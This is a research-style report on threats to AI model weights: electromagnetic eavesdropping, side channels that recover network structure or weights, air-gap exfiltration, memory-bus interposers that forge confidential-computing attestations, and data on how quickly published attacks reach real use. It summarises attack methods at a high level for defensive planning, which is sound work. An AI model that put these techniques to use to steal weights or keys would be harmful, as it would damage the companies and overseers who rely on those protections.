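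Both stories depend heavily on disaffected former officers. Agee became a prominent opponent of the CIA. Peter Wright, the MI5 scientist whose memoir *Spycatcher* described the London operation, wasn't always reliable. He wrote that the Americans had no idea how a Soviet bug found in 1952 worked, but Crypto Museum notes that FBI documents released since show they understood it well. The two memoirs still support each other on the main point, because they describe different agencies using similar methods against the same country.

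Wright also described an operation against the French embassy in London. British scientists noticed that its enciphered traffic carried a faint trace of the original text and built equipment to recover it. They read the embassy's messages from 1960 to 1963.

The public learned of the Montevideo operation nine years after the flat purchase, of the French one after 27 years and of the London one against Egypt after 31, each time from a former intelligence officer. Without these disclosures, the public record would probably contain nothing about the operations, even though two of the world's best-resourced intelligence services considered them worthwhile.

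### Shielding against nobody

Governments that took the threat seriously also made expensive mistakes. From the 1960s, NATO countries spent billions of dollars a year on shielding, but Anderson says they began to realise after the Cold War that "there had usually been nobody listening". Attacks were very rare except on valuable targets that a spy could get close to, such as embassies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the main American targets were diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York. Even there, the Americans used emanations only against the few countries whose computers they couldn't infect with malware.

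So these attacks were feasible throughout the period, but attackers usually had an easier option. RAND's scores for side channels, which rise above 1 only for state operations, fit this history reasonably well.

Governments replaced blanket shielding with a system of zones. They test how far each machine's signals carry and put the leakiest machines furthest from the perimeter. Ordinary commercial equipment usually falls into Zone 2, meaning an eavesdropper 120 metres away should get nothing useful. Some noisy equipment needs a distance of 1,200 metres.

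A data centre on its own fenced site can often provide that distance, although signals also escape along power lines and water pipes. An AI company's office may be more exposed. If the company rents a few floors of a city building, a spy could rent the floor above, much as the CIA did in Montevideo. The machines in an office may not hold any weights, but staff type passwords there and display confidential documents on their screens.

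### What open research has recovered

RAND dates the first unclassified discussion of these attacks to 1985, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed how to use a modified television set to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance. Anderson points to brief public references to the problem in RAND's own reports from 1967 and 1970. By either account, open research began at least two decades after the military had recovered messages from across a street.

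It has since covered a wide range of equipment. Hans-Georg Wolf recovered card and PIN data from a cash machine, Markus Kuhn recovered the image on a laptop's screen, and a Dutch campaign group showed in 2006 that it could eavesdrop on the voting machines used for most of the country's ballots.

In the $3,000 experiment that RAND cites, Genkin and colleagues (2016) recovered a secret key within seconds from a laptop in the next room while it decrypted messages they had chosen. The attack works only if the eavesdropper can get the victim's computer to process suitable messages. The developers of the encryption software changed it to block this method.

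Some researchers have attacked AI hardware. Maia and colleagues (2022) held a $3 magnetic sensor near a graphics card's power cable and worked out the structure of the neural network running on the card. *TPUXtract* (Kurian and colleagues, 2025) recovered the settings of each layer of a network on a Google Edge TPU, a small AI chip for devices such as cameras. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath and colleagues, 2025) went further and recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and similar devices. *ModelSpy* (2026) inferred the structure of networks running on ordinary graphics cards from up to six metres away, including through a wall.

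| Target | Position of the receiver | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Voting machine | Tens of metres away | Which party a voter chose |
| Cash machine | 8 metres away | Card and PIN data |
| Laptop screen | Several rooms away, through three plasterboard walls | The picture |
| Laptop running encryption software | Next room | A secret key |
| Graphics cards (*ModelSpy*) | Up to 6 metres away | A network's structure |
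| Graphics card (Maia) | Beside the power cable | A network's structure |
| Edge TPU | At the chip | The settings of each layer |
| Jetson modules | At the chip | Weights |

The amount of information researchers can recover from AI systems drops quickly with distance. From a few metres away, they have recovered only a network's structure. To recover the weights, they put a probe right next to the chip and took repeated measurements while the network processed known inputs.

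That is very different from a working data centre, where a large accelerator sits under a cooler inside a closed server, surrounded by others that are also radiating. A large language model is far bigger than the networks in the *BarraCUDA* experiments and is spread over many of these chips, each of which may be working on several customers' requests at once. An attacker would have to repeat the measurements on many chips without anyone noticing the probe.

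RAND nevertheless warns that accelerators may be more vulnerable than older hardware because they are relatively new. It mentions temperature, sound and power consumption as possible ways to leak weights and the keys that protect them. The keys seem a more realistic target than the weights, as in the cloud attacks. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on weights in the laboratory on small devices, but such attacks remain theoretical for the machines that run the largest models.

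### Getting data out of isolated networks

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. An attacker who gets malware into one still has to get the data out. Researchers have found many covert channels for this, in which the malware uses an ordinary part of the computer as a transmitter.

RAND lists several attacks that need physical closeness. CASPER sends data as ultrasound from a computer's internal speaker. Other methods use the cable to a hard drive as a 6 GHz radio antenna, or make the memory wiring emit a Wi-Fi signal. AirHopper (2014), by Guri and colleagues, uses radio emissions from a computer's display cable, which a mobile phone up to seven metres away can receive at 13 to 60 bytes per second. Guri's group has also used flashing lights and heat, though heat carries only a few bits per hour between neighbouring computers.

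Real attackers have instead used USB devices to attack air-gapped networks. The security company ESET examined every known malware framework for these networks over 15 years. RAND reports that ESET found 17, all of which used USB devices and were suspected of links to states.

The definition didn't make that result inevitable, because malware that transmitted by sound or radio would have qualified. *Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022), a presentation of the ESET study, defines such a framework as malware that provides an offline, covert means of communication between an isolated system and the attacker.

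USB drives can carry the malware in as well as the data out, while the published channels only help once the malware is inside. Nearly half of the frameworks could also carry commands in and bring the results back, and nearly half exploited software flaws to start automatically when someone plugged in the drive. A drive can also hold a terabyte, which would take more than 500 years to send through AirHopper at its top speed.

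Later cases follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes ESET's findings about GoldenJackal, a group that stole information from isolated government systems in Europe on at least three occasions, also using USB drives.

The best-known possible exception is badBIOS, which RAND lists as an example of malware communicating across an air gap. In 2013 the security consultant Dragos Ruiu reported that infected computers seemed to be exchanging data by ultrasound. Other specialists found no sign of such malware in files from the machines, and nobody has since confirmed the report, so it shouldn't count as observed use.

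Seventeen cases are not many. If 16% of all such frameworks used sound, light, heat or radio, a random sample of 17 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The known frameworks also aren't a random sample, because they are the ones defenders found. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, USBStealer, dates to 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. With a similar delay, a framework built in 2018 would still be unknown today.

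Even so, the lack of reports about exotic channels is better evidence that attackers don't use them than the earlier lack of reports was for emanations. The microphone in Montevideo left no trace on the Egyptians' machine. A covert channel needs malware on the victim's computer, and analysts who find the malware can take it apart to see how it communicates. They have done this many times and have repeatedly found that it used USB drives.

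Spies use radio to get secrets out of guarded buildings, but in the known cases they had planted the transmitters. In 1984 the Americans found bugs in sixteen IBM typewriters at their Moscow embassy. Each bug stored eight key presses at a time, then sent them in a single burst. A modern version is much cheaper. RAND found USB cables with a hidden chip for remote control on sale for as little as $180.

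Isolated networks also connect to the outside by accident. One expert told RAND that this happened about 300 times a year on classified networks designed to have no outside connection. An attacker with malware already inside might only have to wait for such a connection. A company that wants to isolate its weights would probably gain more by controlling USB ports, searching for planted devices and testing for accidental connections than by silencing its computers' speakers.

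### Devices on the memory bus

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the people who run the server. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory and can produce an attestation, a signed statement that a genuine, protected machine is running the expected software. An AI company could use attestation to decide whether to send the key for its weights to a server it doesn't control.

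Three attacks published in autumn 2025 defeated these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. They exploit a compromise that manufacturers made for speed. On the affected systems, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who can watch or redirect the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values, or put old encrypted data back without the processor detecting the change.

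| Attack | Cost of the device | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | DDR4 | Read and changed data protected by Intel's SGX; defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted the key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Extracted attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a machine protected by SEV-SNP |

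Battering RAM, a board built by De Meulemeester and colleagues, behaves normally while the computer starts up and checks its memory. When the researchers flip a switch, the board begins to redirect the processor's requests. WireTap, by Seto and colleagues, only records the traffic. Their second-hand equipment was too slow for a server at full speed, so they slowed the memory down. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the method to DDR5, which newer servers use. DDRop has since defeated both TDX and SEV-SNP.

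An attacker with stolen attestation keys can make an unprotected machine look protected. This is especially dangerous for AI companies, which might trust the forged attestation and send the attacker their model weights or the key that decrypts them. Chuang and colleagues showed that such forgery also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, which relies partly on the main processor's attestation.

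Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks on memory are outside the threat model for these products, so they never promised to stop them. Their position is consistent, and a complete fix would probably require new hardware with slower or more expensive memory protection. But their position only clarifies who is responsible for preventing the attack. It doesn't affect whether the attack works, so a planner shouldn't lower a feasibility rating because of it.

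Companies buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the cloud operator, whose staff are the people who can most easily open a server. If physical attacks are out of scope, the customer still has to trust those staff, or at least the locks, cameras and inspections that keep them from tampering.

All three attacks need physical access to the server, and the researchers also had administrator control of it. A dishonest technician may already have one or both. An attacker could also tamper with memory modules before delivery, though someone would still have to control the server once it was running.

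RAND wrote in 2024 that probably only large organisations that regularly carry out physical attacks would develop the skill to break into protected hardware. A $50 circuit board that defeats some hardware protections weakens that argument, because specialists had to design the first one but copying the published design is much easier. RAND's OC3 includes an insider who already has access. For that insider, a score of 1 for penetrating physical hardware security now looks too low, at least on servers that rely on the affected protections.

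There is better evidence about criminals gaining physical access to computers than about the attacks that require it. RAND describes thieves who posed as overnight cleaners at a London branch of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and fitted keystroke recorders to its computers in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In Chicago, robbers overpowered a guard and stole servers from a data centre that criminals had already broken into several times. Criminals have therefore met the hardest precondition for a memory-bus attack, which is physical access, although they did not need to defeat encrypted memory in either case.

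The lack of reported victims is only weak evidence so far that the attack isn't being used. The cheap versions have been public for little more than a year, and few thieves have yet had a reason to target data that only confidential computing protects. Real use could also be hard to spot, because the attacker can remove the board afterwards and a forged attestation carries a valid signature. The best way to catch an attacker is probably to open the server while the board is still inside, but a data centre's staff may seldom do this, and the customer renting the machine can't.

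## How often do laboratory attacks reach real use, and how long does it take?

The cheap attacks on memory buses became public only in autumn 2025, and criminals have often taken longer than the time since then to adopt a published attack. In five well-documented cases, the first known use came between just over a year and about six years after the demonstration. These cases are poor evidence of how often laboratory attacks reach real use, because they include only attacks that were used. The best figures on frequency are for software, where about 14 flaws were first found to be used in attacks for every 1,000 newly published in the first half of 2026.

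### Five published attacks that criminals or spies used

| Attack | Public demonstration | First documented use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying with a stolen chip card without its PIN | February 2010 | May 2011 | 15 months |
| Forging a digital signature by exploiting MD5 | First collision in 2004; forged certificate in 2008 | February 2010 | About 6 years from the first collision; 1–2 years from the forged certificate |
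| Relaying the signal of a keyless car's key | 2011 | Unexplained devices from 2013; a relay device examined in 2016 | 2–6 years |
| Redirecting text messages through the telephone network | About 2014 | January 2017 | 2–3 years |
| Taking over a computer with a USB device that poses as a keyboard | August 2014 | February 2020 | 5½ years |

Some of these dates are less certain than others. The starting date for the telephone attack comes from a news report rather than the original research, and nobody had examined the devices that car thieves were using in 2013.

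### A stolen card that accepts any PIN

When a customer types a PIN into a shop's terminal, the terminal usually sends it to the card's chip, which replies that the PIN is right or wrong. In 2010, Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues showed in *Chip and PIN is Broken* that nothing authenticates this reply. A device placed between the card and the terminal can tell the terminal that the PIN was right without passing it to the card. The card then processes the payment as if the customer had signed, and the receipt reads "Verified by PIN". The researchers built the device from about $200 of parts and a laptop, and it worked on live terminals at three shops.

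Some people in the payments industry replied that the equipment was too bulky and that thieves would have too little time before the owner cancelled the card. Some still called the attack theoretical. Murdoch and colleagues answered that criminals who already made miniature card skimmers could easily shrink the equipment.

Criminals soon used the attack. In May 2011 a French banking body noticed that someone in Belgium was using about a dozen cards stolen in France. Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues (2015) describe their forensic examination of the forgeries in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*. X-rays showed the chip from a stolen card wired to a second, programmable chip, both hidden in the plastic body of another stolen card. The forgers had locked the second chip so that nobody could read its program, so the investigators measured the card's power use, a side channel, and saw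 the second chip answer the PIN check without communicating with the stolen one.

Ferradi puts the loss at under €600,000, from 7,000 transactions with 40 modified cards. That is an average of under €15,000 per card, which is a good return on cheap parts. Softpedia reports that a court convicted the fraudsters and that new authentication and network checks have since blocked the attack.

The true delay may have been shorter than 15 months, because the ring had presumably used some cards before anyone noticed. Criminals may even have found the attack before the researchers did. Bank customers had been telling Murdoch's team about thieves who used their cards without any chance to learn the PIN, but the banks almost always refused to release the records that could have shown what happened. Some people in the industry said the card companies had known about the weakness since 2002.

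### Flame's own version of a published attack

MD5 is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. Because a digital signature is computed from the fingerprint, a signature on either file is valid for both.

Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced the first MD5 collisions in 2004. The two colliding files could differ only in a block of random-looking data, which made them hard to use for much harm. In 2007 Marc Stevens and colleagues removed this limit with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker decides how each file begins. In 2008 they used it to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites.

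The demonstration persuaded Microsoft and several governments to tighten their rules, and Microsoft's ban on new MD5 signatures took effect in January 2009. But Microsoft overlooked a licensing service that still used MD5. According to CWI, the Dutch research institute where Stevens worked, someone apparently exploited that service in February 2010 to obtain a certificate that could sign Windows updates. The Flame spying program used the certificate to spread between computers disguised as a genuine update. Security companies and Iran's computer emergency team announced that they had discovered Flame in May 2012, more than two years after the forgery.

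Stevens at first assumed that Flame's creators had used the code he published in June 2009. His analysis showed that they had used a previously unknown variant, and he thought they might have been developing it before his code came out. If so, the eight months between the code's release and the forgery don't measure how long it takes to turn a paper into an attack.

Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later reconstructed much of the method from a single certificate. Their closest fit needed about 40,000 hours on one processor core, or three days on about 560 cores, for each attempt. That is about 27 times as much computation as the published attack needed, and they proved that even the most efficient version of Flame's method would need about four times as much as the published attack. They concluded that Flame's creators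 had expertise in cryptanalysis but showed no sign of superior techniques, and probably cared more about making the attack work than making it efficient.

Flame therefore suggests that a state can independently develop an attack similar to an academic one, perhaps at the same time, and that the public may learn of it years later. It is a poor example of attackers copying academics.

In at least one other case, the public record suggests that spies had an attack at least five years before it was publicly reported. Kaspersky's *Equation Group* describes two modules, recovered from a spying group's tools, that could reprogram the firmware (built-in control software) of more than a dozen brands of hard drive. Lawfare notes that a 2008 NSA catalogue, which *Der Spiegel* published in 2013, already contained examples of malware hidden in disk firmware.

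### Cars, telephones and USB devices

Keyless cars unlock when they can communicate with the right key, on the assumption that it is close by. Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011) disproved this assumption in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* by placing one antenna beside the car and another within a few metres of the key, and relaying the car's signal between them. Encryption didn't help, because the relay didn't need to read the messages. The attack worked on all ten models they tested, from eight manufacturers, with the key up to 50 metres from the car.

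In 2016 the German motoring club ADAC repeated the attack with modified consumer electronics. The attack had been affordable from the start, as Francillon and colleagues had put the cost of their equipment at $100 to $1,000. The Truth About Cars (2016) nevertheless described earlier laboratory devices as costing thousands of dollars, in contrast to ADAC's cheap equipment.

From 2013, police reported devices that opened cars without damage, according to Gardner Business Media's *Black Box Break-In Device in the News Again*. At first thieves mostly stole valuables from inside. By late 2016 there were reports of thieves driving the cars away, according to Claims Journal's *NICB Uncovers Abilities of Relay Attack Units Increasingly Used in Auto Thefts* (2016). The National Insurance Crime Bureau, an American insurers' body, bought one of the devices through a security expert and used it to start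 half of the 35 models it tested. Safe Home Alabama's *Car-Stealing 'Mystery Device' Uncovered* adds that such units were meant for manufacturers to test their own security. Thieves could buy a finished tool, so they did not need to read the research.

The telephone case involved Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), a protocol from the 1970s that lets networks worldwide work together. Anyone with access to one operator's network can redirect messages meant for another operator's customers. The public has known of the weakness since around 2014, according to PYMNTS's *O2 Confirms Hack That Wiped Out Some German Customers Bank Accounts*. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited SS7 flaws to empty Germans' bank accounts* reports that, after a later demonstration on a US congressman's phone, the founder of a mobile security company said the average person didn't need to worry about most such attacks.

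In January 2017 criminals used SS7 to steal from German bank customers. They had already phished the victims' passwords, but the banks also texted a one-time code for each transfer. The thieves redirected those texts to their own phones through a foreign operator's network. The operator O2-Telefonica confirmed the attack in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mobile Hackers Intercept Bank 2FA to Drain Accounts*. Customers notice when their accounts are emptied, so this kind of theft is likely to be detected. Someone who used SS7 only to read messages could have started much earlier without leaving such an obvious sign.

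The USB case shows that the delay can depend on what counts as the same attack. Black Hat's *BadUSB* (2014) describes a talk in which researchers reprogrammed the controller chips inside ordinary USB sticks so that they could pose as other devices. In February 2020 the FBI discovered that FIN7, a criminal group, had been mailing malicious USB devices to American businesses. When an employee plugged one in, it posed as a keyboard and typed commands that downloaded malware. But according to the FBI's *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022), these were commercial products built for that purpose. A planner should rate the two attacks separately, because the alert is evidence that criminals use devices that pose as keyboards, but not that anyone has reprogrammed an ordinary stick to attack a victim.

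### What the cases have in common

Each attack offered a clear reward: goods, cars, money from bank accounts, ransom payments or, for Flame, access to computers across the Middle East. Each also took little effort to repeat once the attackers had done the difficult work. One design of forged card worked in many shops, and Flame's certificate was valid on every version of Windows.

In most of the cases, an earlier defence had also blocked an easier attack. Chips made cards harder to copy, and PINs made stolen ones harder to use. Electronic keys stopped thieves from just forcing the ignition, and banks' one-time codes meant a phished password was no longer enough. Flame fits this pattern closely, because its creators needed the MD5 collision only for newer versions of Windows. Certificates from Microsoft's licensing service could already sign code that Windows Vista and earlier versions accepted.

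FIN7 is an exception. It already had a productive phishing operation, and UCLA's *The FIN7 Cyber Actors Targeting US Businesses through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* describes the parcels as an additional tactic. The devices were cheap enough that the group could try them before running out of easier methods. Attackers may therefore use an exotic attack that costs very little even when they have an easier route.

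Several attacks have no known victims after a decade or more. Rowhammer and AirHopper, which sends data from an isolated computer by radio, both date from 2014, and an attack that extracts a decryption key from a laptop in the next room dates from 2016. Spectre is almost nine years old. A stolen decryption key or full control of a server can be worth far more than a car, so a low payoff is unlikely to be the reason. But these attacks are much harder to repeat. Rowhammer results vary between memory chips, an eavesdropper has to find a suitable place near every new victim, and AirHopper needs malware on the computer first.

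The comparison is only suggestive, because the three shared features are easy to find in hindsight and nobody has tested whether they predict which attacks criminals will adopt. They also fit profit-seeking criminals better than states. A thief who wants one AI company's weights needs the attack to work only once or a few times, and the target is worth a large investment. Flame is the closest precedent among the five, because its creators used world-class expertise to forge a single certificate.

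### How many software flaws attackers exploit

Researchers have much better statistics for software. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, counted 495 flaws with first-time evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026 (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). That was equal to 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will ever exploit a given flaw, because many of the 495 were published in earlier years and some of the flaws published in 2026 will be exploited later. The ratio also falls when researchers publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit as many as before, and this is largely what has happened. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from Cisco's threat researchers showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year,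 while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose 37%. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one.

Even for software, the measured rate of exploitation depends heavily on who is counting and how much evidence they require. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google found exploitation had grown by almost 100%, while VulnCheck's count of 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 is only about 12% above its average for a half-year in 2025. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 exploited flaws and put CISA's figure at 82. VulnCheck's total is six times CISA's, although all three were tracking the same attackers.

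### How much public exploit code changes the odds

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the chance that attackers will soon exploit a flaw. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues described the original version in 2019. In their statistical model, a published proof of concept multiplied the odds of exploitation by about 4.5 and a ready-to-use attack tool by about seven, with other factors held constant.

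These multipliers don't prove that publishing code causes attacks. Researchers tend to write code for flaws in popular products, which attackers would want to exploit anyway, and some code appears only after attacks begin.

Most flaws with public exploit code also go unused. VulnCheck (2026) found exploit code for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025. That year it added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, and about 422 of them (47.7%) had 2025 identifiers. Even if all 422 had public code, they would make up only 4% of the 10,480. Attackers can also exploit flaws that have no public code. About a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

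Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August, 87% of the total for 2025. The most common reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code, and AI-generated fakes had become common for well-publicised flaws. A rating scheme that checks only whether someone has posted a "proof of concept" will therefore raise the ratings of some flaws when the posted material contains no working exploit.

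### How quickly exploitation begins

The same company's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence that someone had exploited it:

| Time after publication | Newly exploited flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
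| 2–4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

Attackers were using nearly a quarter of these flaws by the time they were published. One flaw in nine had been public for more than four years before attackers used it. Long delays are therefore not unusual even for software, where attackers can copy and test an exploit at almost no cost.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the median delay before exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The share exploited within 31 days was about 38% in both 2025 and early 2026, so the drop came from flaws that attackers took longer to exploit. The surge in new flaws may explain part of the drop, since attackers now have more recent flaws to choose from. VulnCheck describes early exploitation as steady rather than accelerating, but warns that evidence often surfaces long after publication.

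### Why these rates transfer poorly to hardware

The 1.4% rate is for software entries, which usually describe one flaw in one product. "Rowhammer" covers a large family of attacks on many kinds of memory, so it would be a mistake to use that rate as the chance that Rowhammer, or a cache attack, ever reaches real use. If a family contains 100 separate flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers use at least one is about 76%. RAND's attack vectors are broader still, so a rate for individual flaws could badly understate the chance that somebody uses the vector.

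Another reason to expect a higher rate for hardware is that hardware researchers mostly study widely used processors and memory, while the software total includes thousands of flaws in obscure products that few attackers would care about.

An exploit for a popular program usually works on every unpatched copy, so an attack that succeeds once can be repeated thousands of times. Hardware and physical attacks are harder to repeat, so their costs don't fall as quickly.

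Attackers have to use a software flaw before most victims install the fix, but they have less reason to hurry with a weakness in a chip. Seeing no attacks in the first year is therefore less reassuring for hardware than for software.

Defenders are also much more likely to notice a software exploit than a receiver in the next room. A planner needs to know the chance of an attack on one particular company, which even a perfect count of attacks worldwide would not provide. The software rates are most useful as a warning that few published attacks reach known use. They can't supply the probability for a hardware attack, and neither can the five historical cases, which are too few and too selective.

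### Whether AI is shortening the step

Turning a paper into a working attack takes skilled labour, and AI may be making that labour much cheaper. Almost all the available evidence is about software.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less certain. Exploitation matters most for turning a laboratory attack into a real one, because the published paper has already identified the weakness.

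Records of actual attacks were less alarming in the first half of the year. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, which is close to the ratio for all flaws. One of its researchers told Poireault that AI was so far helping to find flaws more than to exploit them. But many of these flaws were new, and the figure leaves out any attacks in which criminals could be using AI to exploit flaws that people discovered.

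The autumn evidence is more worrying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. The agency considered them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. VulnCheck's figures end in June, so they aren't evidence against a later rise. AI is probably shortening the time from paper to attack for software, although nobody has yet measured by how much.

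None of these findings covers hardware or physical attacks, and the older cases suggest that AI's effect on those will be uneven. Flame's creators needed mathematics, programming and computing time, and AI could now help with much of that. A better programmer would have saved the other groups little time. The card forgers' program was simple, and their main problem was fitting two chips into a piece of plastic. Car thieves needed a radio unit near the key, the bank thieves needed access to a telephone operator, and FIN7 needed employees to open parcels and plug in what they found.

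Processor attacks and Rowhammer are closer to Flame. Much of the work is studying undocumented hardware, adapting published code and running long series of tests, which AI agents can increasingly do. If agents could do most of the work behind an attack such as *Rain*, a much smaller group could attempt it, and adjusting an attack to each new chip would take less effort. The attackers would still have to run their program on the right machine. AI should therefore make much more difference to attacks limited mainly by expertise than to those limited mainly by access.

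## How much does the absence of reported use prove?

Nobody has documented a victim of Rowhammer in twelve years, or of Spectre in almost nine. How much a planner can conclude from this depends mainly on whether anyone would have noticed and reported a real attack. A lack of reports is good evidence that criminals aren't using an attack that victims would quickly notice, but poor evidence that no spy has used a quiet attack once. Even proof that nobody had ever used an attack wouldn't show that it is infeasible, because attackers ignore many workable attacks while something easier is available.

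### Four explanations for silence

An attack may have no reported victims for any of four reasons:

- Nobody uses it, because it fails outside the laboratory or because nobody who wants to use it has the necessary skill or access.
- Attackers use it, but nobody notices.
- Someone has noticed but hasn't told the public. Governments kept quiet about compromising emanations for decades, and a company may keep quiet to protect its reputation.
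- Attackers could use it but hold it back because something cheaper works.

An attack can have no reported use for more than one reason. Criminals might ignore it because phishing pays better, while an intelligence agency uses it undetected.

A defender should respond differently in each case. If the attack doesn't work outside the laboratory, a defence can wait until someone improves the attack. If someone is using it secretly, the defence is already overdue. If attackers are keeping it in reserve, the defender needs the defence by the time it closes the easier routes.

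### The chance of secret use

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far a lack of reports should lower the estimated chance that a real attacker has used an attack. Let p be that chance as estimated before considering the lack of reports, and let d be the detection probability, the chance that someone would have noticed and publicly reported such use by now.

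There are two ways to end up with no reports. Either nobody used the attack, which has probability 1 − p, or somebody used it and no report followed, which has probability p(1 − d). Together these come to 1 − pd. The chance of use, given no reports, is therefore

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. If d is 5%, the chance of use falls to 0.19 ÷ 0.99, or about 19%. If d is 90%, it falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2%. The inputs here and in the table are illustrative, not measurements of real attacks.

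| Estimate before considering the silence (p) | After silence, d = 5% | After silence, d = 50% | After silence, d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 11% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 49% | 33% | 9% |

When d is low, the final estimate is almost the same as p, so it rests on the planner's reasons for choosing p. RAND's warning that most state operations stay hidden is a reason to use a low d, but not a reason to raise p for any particular attack.

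The detection probability also depends on how often attackers use the attack. If each use has an independent 1% chance of becoming public, a single use will almost certainly stay secret, but 500 uses will produce at least one report about 99% of the time. A lack of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread criminal use than against a single theft of model weights. This calculation fails if none of the victims can notice the attack, because repeated use then doesn't make a report more likely.

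### Estimating the detection probability

A planner can start with the traces an attack leaves. Investigators could X-ray forged bank cards, but an attacker can remove a circuit board fitted to a server's memory before anyone examines it.

Permitted tests measure detection more directly. Monitoring at AWS, Google and Cloudflare missed the researchers' attacks, even though AWS and Google knew in advance which machines the team would target and when. Three tests are a small sample. Monitoring that catches 63% of such attacks would still miss all three about 5% of the time, if the tests were independent. A more convincing reason to expect misses is that Hertogh and colleagues know of no mechanism that would let a hypervisor reliably detect their attack. Such tests can only set an upper limit on d, because an operator that notices an attack may not report it publicly.

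Operators can also search their old records, as Cloudflare did. The result is more informative if the operator first checks that the search finds the researchers' own attacks in those records. If it misses them, finding no other attacks is very weak evidence that there were none.

### Why attackers ignore workable attacks

Two Microsoft researchers looked at a similar puzzle among ordinary internet users, most of whom neglected basic precautions, although fewer than 5% a year had an account hijacked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, found the explanation in the attacker's costs. A criminal who attacks millions of people can't tell in advance which of them are careless or rich, so the attack has to pay on average:

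expected profit = chance that no fraud check stops the theft × expected takings from everyone attacked − cost of attacking them all

Their example is a criminal who guesses that bank customers use their dog's name as a password. Suppose 1% of customers do, a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of those, and it can find the bank username for 1% of those. The attack then opens one account per million customers. If 100 criminals try it, they all get into the same account and have to share the money. The attack would work on that one customer, but nobody could make a living from it.

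An attack may also go unused because attackers have an easier one. Florêncio and Herley give the example of the chip-and-PIN attack by Murdoch's team. They saw no need for criminals to attack the PIN, because European shops accepted American cards that lacked the PIN protection. But the ring with the forged French cards was already using the attack in 2011, when their paper came out. The ring may have had French cards and no American ones. An easier alternative is a plausible explanation for almost any lack of reported use, so a planner should check that the attacker in question could use that alternative.

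Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, considered when attackers switch. Building a new exploit costs a lot at the start, while continuing with an old one costs very little, although it earns less as people install patches. In their model, the best time to wait before introducing a new exploit is

T = (1/δ) × log(C/r − A)

Here C is the cost of building the exploit, r is the revenue from each compromised machine, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A grows with the number of extra machines the new exploit would reach. The attacker waits longer when the exploit is expensive and less when it would reach many new machines.

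They compared the model with two million attack records from the security company Symantec. For about 800 days after a first attack, a second was more likely to reuse the old vulnerability than to target a new one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploits. Earlier research they cite found that attackers used only about 100 of 50,000 known vulnerabilities.

The records support the general idea better than the exact model, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce a similar pattern. The data include only attacks that Symantec's products could recognise.

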